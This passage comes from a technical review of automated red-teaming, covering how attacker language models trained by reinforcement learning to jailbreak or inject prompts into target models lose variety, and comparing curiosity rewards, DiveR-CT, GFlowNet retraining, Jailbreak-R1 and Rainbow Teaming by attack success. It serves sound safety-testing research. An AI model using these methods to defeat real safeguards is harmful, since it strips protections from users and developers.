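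Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. This seems to reverse the usual trade-off between success and variety, but it may result from how the team measured diversity. They compared each attacker's successful attacks, so an attacker that succeeded with most of the disguises had attacks from more disguises and examples to compare than one that succeeded with only a few, even if it always followed its instructions in the same way.

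The diversity figures can't be compared with those of Beutel and colleagues, because the two teams used different embedding models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six such models, including NVIDIA's, on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. The pairs that one model placed near a cosine similarity of 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76, while those that another model placed there averaged 0.19. The models mostly ranked the pairs in a similar order, so comparing attackers within one study is more reliable than comparing them across studies.

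The team also tried adding a reward for diversity. They first had the untrained Qwen3-8B write a set of reference attacks, then rewarded the attacker in training for writing attacks with low average similarity to that set. This reward encourages an attacker to differ from the untrained model but not to vary its own output, so an attacker that wrote one unusual attack over and over could still earn a high diversity reward.

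In one configuration, with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge and one pass through the data, the extra reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on held-out goals. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model, but the team couldn't identify anything new in them when they read them.

When the researchers included the same reward in their best configuration, training collapsed, and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on the training goals. They call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. One possible cause is that they summed the two rewards with equal weight instead of multiplying them. With a sum, a failed attack still earns credit for diversity if it resembles nothing in the reference set, so the attacker can drift towards unusual text that doesn't work as an attack.

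The size of the success reward would then matter a lot. The main text sets it at 1, but the appendix on diversity gives 0.2, which may be a misprint. Suppose the diversity reward is 1 minus an attack's similarity to the references, and that a failed attack has a similarity of 0.3 and a successful one 0.6. If success is worth 1, the successful attack gets a total reward of 1.4 and the failed one gets 0.7. If success is worth 0.2, the successful attack gets only 0.6, less than the failed one. Without a diversity reward, the size of the success reward would hardly matter, because the update rescales the rewards within each group.

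This can't be the whole explanation, since the appendix gives the same reward values for the configuration that worked. The two configurations also differed in their target, judge and number of passes, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Repeat runs would have helped, but every result in the paper comes from a single run, and each pass took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H100 processors each. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise from 34% to 85% on the training goals. It could more plausibly explain the rise from 21% to 29% on the held-out goals, since the success rates of Beutel and colleagues' single-step injection attackers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs.

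## Why the combination helps, and why attacks still narrow

Reinforcement learning can narrow an attacker's range of attacks even when many different ones would succeed. If training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, the optimal policy has a known formula, which shows how strongly training favours one attack over another.

### The policy that training aims for

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting attacker writes attack y, R(y) the reward for that attack and β the weight of the penalty. Training seeks the policy π with the highest value of

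Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible attacks. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the solution in a few lines. Raising π(y) slightly changes the total at a rate of R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the best policy this rate is the same for every attack, since otherwise moving some probability to an attack with a higher rate would improve the total. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals R(y)/β plus a constant, and

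π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The constant cancels when comparing two attacks, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose the starting attacker is equally likely to write two attacks, one with a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.8. With β at 0.05, the best policy writes the better attack exp(2), or about 7, times as often as the other. With β at 0.005, the weight Tava used, the ratio is exp(20), or about 500 million, so the second attack practically disappears even though its reward is only slightly lower.

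GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective causes narrowing, whichever algorithm optimises it. They add that an attack can stay rare even when it works as well as any other. If one attack starts out 1,000 times as likely as another and both earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio at 1,000 to 1 for every value of β. At a β of 0.05, the rarer attack would need about 0.35 more reward to become equally likely. They propose adding such a bonus to the reward for good outputs that the starting model rarely produces. This increased variety in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

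### When every success earns the same reward

Many attackers, including Tava's, earn 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula is much less worrying in this case because all successes earn the same reward, so a small β removes the failures and leaves the successes in their starting proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this ideal the filtered model, because sampling from the starting model and discarding every failure would give the same result.

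Real training may not reach the filtered model, because a language model can learn to repeat one successful output far more easily than it can learn to avoid every failure while keeping everything else unchanged. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, where a sequence succeeds if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences succeed. The trained model chooses each token using only the one before it, so it can't match the last token to the first in general, but it can repeat a single token throughout. At a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would put about 49% on the six successful sequences that don't repeat one token. A less restricted model, which could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when the penalty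 was weak enough.

Chance can narrow a policy too. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy choosing among 300 responses. Two sets of 20 were correct, with the same reward and the same starting probability. Each update used only 8, 16 or 32 samples, so one set usually appeared more often by luck. The update reinforced that set more, which made it more likely to appear next time, and the gap between the two sets' probabilities grew. Smaller samples generally widened the gap more.

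In 832 of 900 further runs, some with sets of unequal size, one set became so rare that it would appear less than once per update on average. That set recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs, since training can't reinforce a response that the policy no longer produces. The simulation is much simpler than a language model, and Li and colleagues were studying mathematical reasoning, but an attacker also learns from small groups of samples.

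A stronger penalty would preserve more variety at some cost in success. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a penalty, while a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy in training. Dymetman gives a formula for the β at which the ideal policy would succeed at a chosen rate μ, if the starting model succeeds at a rate A:

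β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A))

Tava's attackers began with a success rate of about 4.2%. For a success rate of 90%, the formula gives a β of about 0.19, nearly 40 times the value Tava used. This suggests the penalty could have been much stronger, but the three-token model collapsed at about this β, so it might not preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty can only oppose the pressure to collapse. It instead changes the objective, dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. This is meant to make outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards, which is also the aim of GFlowNets, another way to train attackers.

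### What separate goals change

With separate goals, there is a best policy for each goal g:

π*(y given g) ∝ π₀(y given g) × exp(R(y, g)/β)

No single text can earn full reward on every goal, but the exponential still applies within each goal, so an attacker with 100 goals can collapse to 100 attacks, one for each goal.

This would barely change the usual diversity score. Suppose an attacker writes ten attacks for each of 100 goals, with an average distance of 0.30 between attacks on different goals and 0.20 between attacks on the same goal. Fewer than 1% of pairs share a goal, so overall diversity is about 0.299. If the attacker instead repeats one attack ten times for each goal, overall diversity falls only to 0.297. Beutel and colleagues compared attacks made at the same attempt number, so their scores apparently contain no pairs that share a goal. This would explain how their single-step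 injection attacker could score almost as high as the prompted one while repeating itself on each goal.

Attacks on different goals can also converge on a single template. This is more likely because the attacker uses the same weights for all goals, so an update that makes an opening more probable for one goal usually makes it more probable for others.

### Why weak attacks must sometimes succeed

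The rule that Tava used to compare each attack with the rest of its group belongs to an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group teaches the attacker something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability of such a group, for K independent attempts that each succeed with probability s:

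P(usable group) = 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

The table applies this to groups of 16.

| Success rate per attempt | Usable groups |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 4.2% | 50% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

The attacker learns as little from a goal that is too easy as from one that is too hard. When goals vary in difficulty, fewer groups are usable than the average success rate suggests. In Tava's first study, the average success rate was about 4.2%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 50% of groups would be usable, but only 39% were. If half the goals had a success rate of 8.4% and the rest had zero, the formula would give 38%, close to the observed figure.

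Rare successes can also start the narrowing. When one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 when half succeed. At a 1% success rate, about 93% of usable groups contain exactly one success, so a few lucky attacks largely determine what the attacker learns first. In Tava's three original runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage over the first three updates. Their share had fallen to 2% to 8% by the last three updates, but the attacks were still narrowing, so single successes can't fully explain it.

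A graded reward, such as the probability of "yes" that Beutel and colleagues used, avoids ties between failures. But with GRPO, it can give meaningless differences a large effect. If 16 failed attacks have probabilities between 0.1% and 0.3%, GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, which makes their advantages about as large as those in a group with both real successes and failures.

When the success rate is effectively zero, a better-tuned algorithm may not help. Yin and colleagues trained a small attacker with PISmith, their earlier method for learning from scarce successes. The attacker failed on all 560 test injections, with ten attempts at each, when trained directly against either GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, both OpenAI models. They then trained the attacker against easier targets first, keeping the tasks the same.

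| Targets, in order of training | Success within ten attempts against the last target |
|---|---|
| Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

Training against an easier target helps only if the resulting attacker sometimes succeeds against the next target. Yin and colleagues check this before each stage by testing the attacker without training it, which takes much less compute than finding out after a full training run. But each stage starts from the previous stage's attacker, so any narrowing probably carries over. PISmith also has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and instead uses an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the choice of tokens.

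A varied list of goals might provide a similar progression against a single target. Easy goals would give usable groups from the start, and what the attacker learned from them could make the hard goals achievable. But the attacker could also carry a template from the easy goals to all the others in the same way.

### Three runs with a reward for success alone

Two studies that Tava published in November 2026 show how an attacker narrows when it has separate goals but no reward for variety. Both used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the target. The judge was a classifier that checks for the requested behaviour. The 96 training goals came from a public benchmark, and the prompt included no example attacks or descriptions of attack strategies. In the first study, the target was also trained after every second attacker update to refuse attacks that had succeeded.

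After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. Tava calculated the average distance between attacks on the same goal, then divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. A retention of 100% means attacks on the same goal are, on average, as varied as they were before training.

Diversity didn't fall immediately. In one run, it rose to 141% of its starting level after the first update, and in another it reached 166% after the second. After 24 updates, diversity in the three runs was 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting level. Over the same period, success on the first attempt rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%, and the share of pairs that were near-duplicates rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%.

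Some of the loss came from longer attacks. The average length grew in every run and roughly doubled in two. Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, retention was 71%, 68% and 72%.

The agreement between the three runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all used the same 26 test goals. Tava also stopped training earlier than planned, partly because of the budget, after seeing that retention had fallen clearly below 75% in each run. Stopping at that point could make the result look more certain than it is. No human checked the judge's verdicts, and all the diversity figures depend on one embedding model.

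### Tracing the narrowing

The second study repeated the experiment under three conditions: a target that trained as before, a frozen target, and a halved learning rate for the attacker. Each condition had one run of 24 updates. Tava also reanalysed records from the original three runs. The success rates in the table are for all test attacks against the untrained target, so they are comparable across conditions.

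| | Training target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 100% |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Training attacks sharing the most common opening, updates 21 to 24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The last row shows that by the end, most attacks began with the same four words, whatever their goal. The average distance between attacks on different goals also fell, from 0.232 to between 0.124 and 0.178. Separate goals and a judge that checked for each one were not enough to prevent a shared template.

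In the original runs, successful attacks on a goal were less varied than the full set of valid attacks on it after each of the 72 updates. In the three runs, the spread of successful attacks over the first three updates was 73%, 77% and 87% of the full set's. Discarding the failures, as in Dymetman's filtered model, would therefore have reduced diversity somewhat even without further narrowing. The final retention of 61% to 63% was lower still, which suggests that training narrowed the attacks more than filtering alone would, though the two measures cover different goals.

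Attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better. The success rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher when the most similar previous attack on the same goal had succeeded. Attacks with the most common opening had a success rate 5 to 16 points higher.

A weak KL penalty can turn a small difference in success rate into a strong preference. Late in the run with a training target, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. Suppose the starting attacker used both kinds equally often. The filtered model keeps every attack that works, so it would favour the common opening by only 62 to 52, or about 1.2 to 1. But if the attacker can choose only the opening and can't predict which attacks with that opening will succeed, the formula applies to the average rewards of 0.62 and 0.52. With β at 0.005, the best policy then favours the common opening by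 exp(20), or about 500 million to 1. Real attackers are somewhere between these extremes, and 24 updates may not bring them close to either optimum.

Tava doesn't establish this sequence of cause and effect. The common opening might succeed more often because the attacker has been trained more on it, or because the judge more readily counts the replies it draws as successes. The study also didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the original runs, a family of strategies that was overrepresented among successes didn't reliably become more common in the next batch (the correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01).

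The study provides stronger evidence against two other explanations for the narrowing. Each update used up to 512 attacks drawn at random from those with a nonzero advantage. These were about as varied as the full set, so the selection did not cause the narrowing. Large updates can't be the main cause either, because the run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 29% of its diversity.

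### Why a frozen target brought narrowing sooner

Retention fell below 75% after 10 updates with the frozen target and after 16 with the training target. A target that learns to refuse recent successes might force the attacker to keep changing. If so, attacks that resemble an earlier success should have a smaller advantage just after the target has trained, but Tava found no such drop. Over the first 12 updates, their advantage was about 14 points just after the target trained and 13 points at other times.

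Faster learning doesn't fully explain the difference. At attack success rates between 40% and 50%, the attacker whose target was also being trained kept 93% of its diversity on average, compared with 68% for the attacker with a frozen target, though few measurements fell in this range.

Chance may explain some of the gap. The two runs had identical settings until the target first trained, after the second attacker update, and by then their retention already differed by 16 percentage points. The frozen-target run had also made two exceptionally large early updates. But after 12 updates, its retention was well below that of all four runs with a training target, which ranged from 70% to 89%. Training the target may well delay narrowing, then, which is relevant to self-play, where both models train. The delay was temporary, as the gap had nearly closed by update 24. Each target update lasted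 only about 12 optimisation steps, and more thorough training might have a different effect.

### What the two-stage rewards leave unsolved

The similarity reward makes the exponential weighting favour variety across goals. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time gets a reward of about 0.58 if it stays close to its example and 0.30 if it doesn't. With β at 0.05, the best policy would favour the closer attack by about 270 to 1 if both were equally likely at the start. Tava's attackers had no such reward, which may be one reason a single opening came to dominate. However, the reward can't add variety that the examples lack.

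For a given goal, the similarity reward can make collapse more likely, because it rewards every attack for resembling the same example. Multi-step training counters this by lowering the reward for attacks that repeat earlier ones. The best policy then depends on the attacks already in the prompt, so the attacker can still collapse, but to a fixed sequence of five attacks instead of a single one.

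The diversity reward may not need to be very strong. If a familiar attack succeeds 62% of the time and a new one 52%, multiplying success rate by the diversity reward favours the new attack once its diversity reward is 1.2 times as high. A larger gap in success, such as when only one method works at all, would require a larger difference in diversity reward. Tava suggests testing whether a reward for difference can raise diversity without lowering success, but left the reward unchanged in both studies.

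Such a reward would have to measure more than wording. In Tava's second study, the share of three-word sequences that attacks on the same goal had in common barely changed, even as their embeddings moved closer together. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping their attacker's choice of tokens random. An entropy bonus increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and another method stabilised the randomness without displacing the dominant strategy. They recommend rewarding new strategies directly and suggest that varying the attacker's instructions during training might also help. Beutel and colleagues' style reward is an imperfect attempt to reward new strategies.

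## Other ways to train a varied and effective attacker

The two-stage design gets much of its variety before training starts, from the list of goals and example attacks. Other designs get it from a reward for novelty, a store of the attacker's own successes, attacks that people have already written, or a grid of categories that a search has to fill. A tester who uses generated goals has to supply a judge that can check whether each one was met, while several of the alternatives need only a general detector of harmful text.

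### Rewarding attacks that are new to the run

Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds a reward for attacks unlike those the attacker has already written. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and point out that neither part gives the attacker a reason to try anything new. Their total reward for an attack x that draws the reply y is

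R(y) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ₁ log π(x) + λ₂W(x) + λ₃M(x)

R(y) is the judge's score, and the second term is the KL penalty. The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the attacker was unlikely to write x. W measures how new the attack's wording is, and equals the negative of its Self-BLEU score against all earlier attacks. M measures how new its meaning is, and equals the negative of its total cosine similarity to those attacks. Both compare the attack with every earlier one in the training run, so the reward for a successful attack shrinks each time the attacker repeats it. Unlike the diversity reward that Beutel and colleagues used, this also discourages the attacker from reusing a template on a new goal.

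Hong and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, as the attacker. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used a hate-speech classifier as the judge. When the target was another GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the curiosity attacker's attacks were much more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and drew about as many toxic replies. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, its attacks were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. The team suggests that exploration increased success there because successful attacks were harder to find.

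Experiments on the film-review task also tested each term separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording. The wording reward increased both, and all three terms together gave the most variety at a similar success rate. Changing the KL penalty didn't match this, nor did sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable.

Against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with safety training, the method found 196 attacks that drew replies the classifier rated toxic. The four replies printed in the paper are strange, but not toxic in any ordinary sense. In one, the target denied that college football is a real activity. In another, it said that a Chinese cook has no personal life, a reply the classifier rated 88% likely to be toxic. Many of the 196 may therefore be false positives.

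The novelty rewards also need weights. If the weights are too large, the attacker writes unusual attacks that fail, and if they are too small, it settles on a narrow range of attacks. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout but warn that the right ones can depend on the model and task. This may be why the method's success varied so much between runs in OpenAI's jailbreak test.

### Making success a threshold

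Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, replace the fixed weight on success with a threshold. They argue that a tester has little reason to prefer an attack the judge scores at 0.96 to one it scores at 0.83, and that chasing the higher score costs variety. Their attacker maximises novelty while keeping the average judge's score at or above a threshold d:

total reward = novelty + λ × (judge's score − d)

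Training raises λ while the average score is below d and lowers it, but never below zero, once the average is above d. If d is 0.7 and the attacks average 0.5, each update gives success more weight until the average reaches 0.7. A similar constraint keeps the attacks readable.

DiveR-CT also changes the novelty reward, because the original becomes insensitive to repetition as the history of attacks grows. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 attacks and then finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.10. After it repeats that attack 16 times, the average similarity has risen only to 0.11, so the attack still looks novel. DiveR-CT compares a new attack with only the 16 most similar earlier ones, which after 16 repetitions are all copies with a similarity of 1.

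Zhao and colleagues tested the methods by attacking a GPT-2 model tuned to follow instructions. They adjusted the curiosity method's weight on success to match DiveR-CT's success rates, and measured variety only among successful attacks. The Vendi score in the last column estimates how many effectively different attacks a set contains, here apparently as a share of the total. Higher scores mean more variety in all three diversity columns.

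| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Average embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
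| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The curiosity reward accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. At the highest success rates, DiveR-CT's further gain in average distance is only about 1.2 standard errors over three runs, so it could be chance. Its gains in variety of wording and in the Vendi score are more convincing, at about four standard errors. The success rate also stays close to the threshold, so a tester can choose the success rate in advance.

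Adding the nearest-neighbour comparison to the curiosity method produced roughly half of DiveR-CT's gain at the lowest success level, and the rest presumably comes from the constraints. Zhao and colleagues also scored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. Measured success fell most for ordinary reinforcement learning and less for DiveR-CT, which fits the idea that an attacker under less pressure to maximise a score exploits fewer of the judge's mistakes.

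Against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply at its default weight, while DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate and produced more varied attacks. When the team switched the judge to Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks that it had not found before. The judge therefore still limits which subjects the attacks cover, because the attacker gets no reward for a failure that the judge can't detect.

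### Five methods on the same code

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) implemented five methods on the same code, because small differences in PPO code can change results. The methods were ordinary reinforcement learning, curiosity, DiveR-CT, the method from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which rewards variety in the target's replies, and CALM, which rewards novelty at each token. The attackers and targets were all GPT-2 models. Each run had 50,000 queries, and each attack had at most ten tokens.

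The methods with a constraint, DiveR-CT and CALM, balanced success and variety better than ordinary or curiosity-driven reinforcement learning. However, this version of DiveR-CT constrains only readability and maximises success as the other methods do. The result therefore supports the readability constraint and perhaps the nearest-neighbour comparison, but it doesn't test a threshold for success. CALM found high-scoring attacks faster than DiveR-CT, but its attacks were somewhat less diverse.

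No method scored above 0.5 on the benchmark's combined measure of toxicity and diversity. Zheng and colleagues also tried their own novelty reward, which is based on the same diversity measure as the combined score, giving an attacker trained on it an obvious advantage. This reward did much better than curiosity and DiveR-CT at continuing reviews, but only about as well at following instructions.

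The benchmark also compared ways of limiting how far the attacker moves from its starting point, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Zheng and colleagues call both LoRA and the KL penalty necessary, but removing only the penalty made little difference for the curiosity method. Performance fell clearly when they removed both. It is unknown how these results apply to large, safety-trained targets.

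### Exploring first, then imitating the successes

Li and colleagues' simulation showed that training can't reinforce a successful response once the policy has stopped producing it. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing attacks as the attacker explores, then training a new attacker on the successful ones. This reverses the two-stage design, which generates varied attacks before reinforcement learning.

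The first stage uses a GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. The reward for an attack x is

R(x) = exp((1/β) × average log P(toxic)) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

P(toxic) is the judge's probability that a reply is toxic, and the average covers five replies. π₀(x) is the probability that the starting attacker would write x, which keeps the attacks readable. Training minimises

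loss = (log(Z × π(x)/R(x)))²

where Z is a single learned number. If the loss is zero for every attack, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, so the attacker writes each attack in proportion to its reward.

Lee and colleagues set γ to 1, which gives this target the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward. A GFlowNet can therefore also concentrate on a few attacks if β is small. Suppose the starting attacker is equally likely to write two attacks, and the judge gives them toxic probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The ideal GFlowNet would write the first about 3 times as often as the second at a β of 0.1, the value the team used, and about 130,000 times as often at a β of 0.01.

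A more practical difference is that PPO learns mainly from attacks by the current attacker, while the GFlowNet loss applies to any attack, including old ones. About half the updates use stored attacks, and the rest use new ones, some sampled at varied temperatures. The attacker can therefore keep learning from a rare success after it stops writing similar attacks.

The readability term causes a problem of its own. The paper lists two grammatical attacks with similar toxicity scores whose log probabilities under the starting attacker are about −83 and −26. With γ at 1, the ideal GFlowNet would write the second more than 10²⁴ times as often as the first. Lee and colleagues found it hard to choose values of β and γ that gave both success and variety, especially against safety-trained targets, so they added a second stage:

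1. Collect the attacks written during the first stage.
2. Keep those with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log probability above −100.
3. Go back to the starting attacker and train it to imitate the remaining attacks, counting each one equally.

Both attacks in the example would pass the readability filter, and the new attacker would learn equally from each.

### What retraining added

The table shows the success rates of attackers that Lee and colleagues developed against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with safety training. They also tried the same attacks on other models. Each figure is an average over five runs of 1,024 attacks each, with Llama Guard as the judge.

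| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Supervised | 4% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet and retraining | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

Retraining raised success against Gemma from 12% to 85%. A lower β would have raised the GFlowNet's own success rate but made its attacks considerably less varied. In tests with β from 0.01 to 1, retraining balanced success and variety better than the GFlowNet alone and was less sensitive to the choice of β.

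A narrow attacker can fail to transfer to other models. The attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote almost the same attack every time, and that attack worked on Mistral but on none of the other nine models tested. The retrained attacker had at least some success on all ten, and attacks from a version trained against Llama 2 7B Chat worked on GPT-4o 65% of the time.

The curiosity method's 0% is harder to interpret. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues found that a hate-speech classifier scored some refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored the same refusals at 0.02 or below. Hong and colleagues used a classifier of this kind in their Llama 2 test, which is another reason to doubt their 196 successes. But a badly chosen novelty weight could also produce 0%, and the weight that works on an unprotected GPT-2 may be wrong for Gemma.

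With Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second just under two, compared with more than five days for ordinary reinforcement learning. Retraining the attacker for a new target takes little time because the team can score the stored attacks against that target and repeat only the second stage. This worked better than using the old attacker unchanged on each of the five models they tried.

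To find out whether the GFlowNet mattered, they tried to collect attacks from a curiosity run against Llama 2 instead. It produced none that passed the filters, while the GFlowNet produced 9,021. This comparison leaves out a simpler option, which is to sample many attacks from a prompted attacker and train on the successful ones. The prompted attacker succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 2 without any training, so about 110,000 attempts would give a similar number of successes. Training on those would resemble the supervised method that Perez and colleagues used, and would show whether exploration finds anything that repeated sampling doesn't.

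In the last test, Lee and colleagues tuned separate copies of Gemma 2B to refuse attacks from each method, then tested every copy with attacks from all of them. The copy tuned on the full method's attacks was the best at resisting attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist the full method's attacks. This supports using varied attacks as training data, but the competing methods were weak. The curiosity attacks had not worked on Gemma before this tuning, and ordinary reinforcement learning had produced little more than one attack.

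In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the pipeline with newer models. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate a collection of attacks, then applied the GFlowNet and retraining stages with Gemma 3 4B as the target. Success rose from 8% after imitation to 79% at the end, and the attacks became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54. These results support the pipeline as a whole, but the study gives no result for the GFlowNet alone, so it doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

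It also doesn't show whether starting with supervised training helps, because every version includes that step. Lee and colleagues had also started with a GPT-2 trained on 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. Zhao and colleagues criticise this dependence on existing attacks, since a GFlowNet has to encounter a successful attack before it can learn to write similar ones.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

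Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, also begin with existing attacks, but follow imitation with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attack with the rest of its group. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and train in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The attacker learns from 2,000 varied attacks, each with a short plan. The starting model wrote them using selected WildTeaming prompts as examples.
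2. **Warm-up.** The attacker practises on 1,000 goals without a target. An attack earns 1 if a classifier finds that it still pursues its goal, plus up to 1 for differing from the other attacks in its group.
3. **Success.** The attacker trains on another 5,000 goals. A successful attack earns 1 plus the diversity reward, and a failed one earns nothing. The target is a copy of a model with weakened safety training, and two less weakened copies later replace it.

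Each stage helps the attacker learn when early successes are scarce. Imitation makes an attack more likely to work. The warm-up needs no successes, because it rewards the attacker just for staying on its goal and varying its approach. The weakened copies then give the attacker targets it can beat, much as Yin and colleagues' easier targets did.

The diversity reward shares two gaps with the one in the two-stage design. It ranks the attacks in a group from least to most varied, so one of six nearly identical attacks still earns the full reward. It also compares each attack only with others on the same goal. But in the third stage, a failed attack earns nothing, however novel it is.

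Skipping imitation lowered success and diversity by about a tenth. Against GPT-4o, for example, the full method succeeded on 62.0% of goals and the version without imitation on 53.5%. But the version without imitation did slightly better against Vicuna 7B, an older open model, and needed fewer attempts per success on average (1.72 compared with 2.05).

The evidence for the warm-up is weaker. It made the attacks slightly more varied and reduced the number of attempts needed, but didn't raise the success rate much. The weakened targets seem more important, since rewards did not rise steadily when the attacker trained against the original model from the start.

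Guo and colleagues report higher success and diversity than any other jailbreak method they tested, on all eight of their targets. However, the attacker may have practised on some of the test goals, because these came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that they also list as a source of training goals. The comparison also omits curiosity, DiveR-CT and the GFlowNet method, so it doesn't show whether starting with imitation works better than rewarding novelty or retraining on successes.

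### Searching without training the attacker

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, don't train an attacker at all. They define a grid of categories and search for the best attack in each cell. In a harmless version, the rows could be subjects and the columns tones of voice, so one cell would hold the best polite attempt to make the target name the capital of Australia. Their main experiments used ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. Each round works as follows:

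1. The system picks an attack from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak attacks.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell.
3. If the wording is still too close to the original, the system discards the new attack.
4. The target answers the new attack, and a judge compares this answer with the one drawn by the attack already in the cell. The attack with the more harmful answer keeps the place.

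*RainbowPlus* (2025), a later search method, describes this as an extension of MAP-Elites, an older evolutionary algorithm that also keeps the best solution for each combination of features. The judge compares two answers because any fixed scale has a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, scores can't show whether a new attack is better.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the grid worked on Llama 2 7B Chat. That figure isn't comparable with a trained attacker's success rate, because each cell holds the best of about 20 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of working, about 92% of the cells would still end up with a working attack.

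The attacks can become less varied even though no weights change. Without the wording check, success rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied the same effective prompts into many cells. The categories guarantee variety only if the rewritten attacks fit them.

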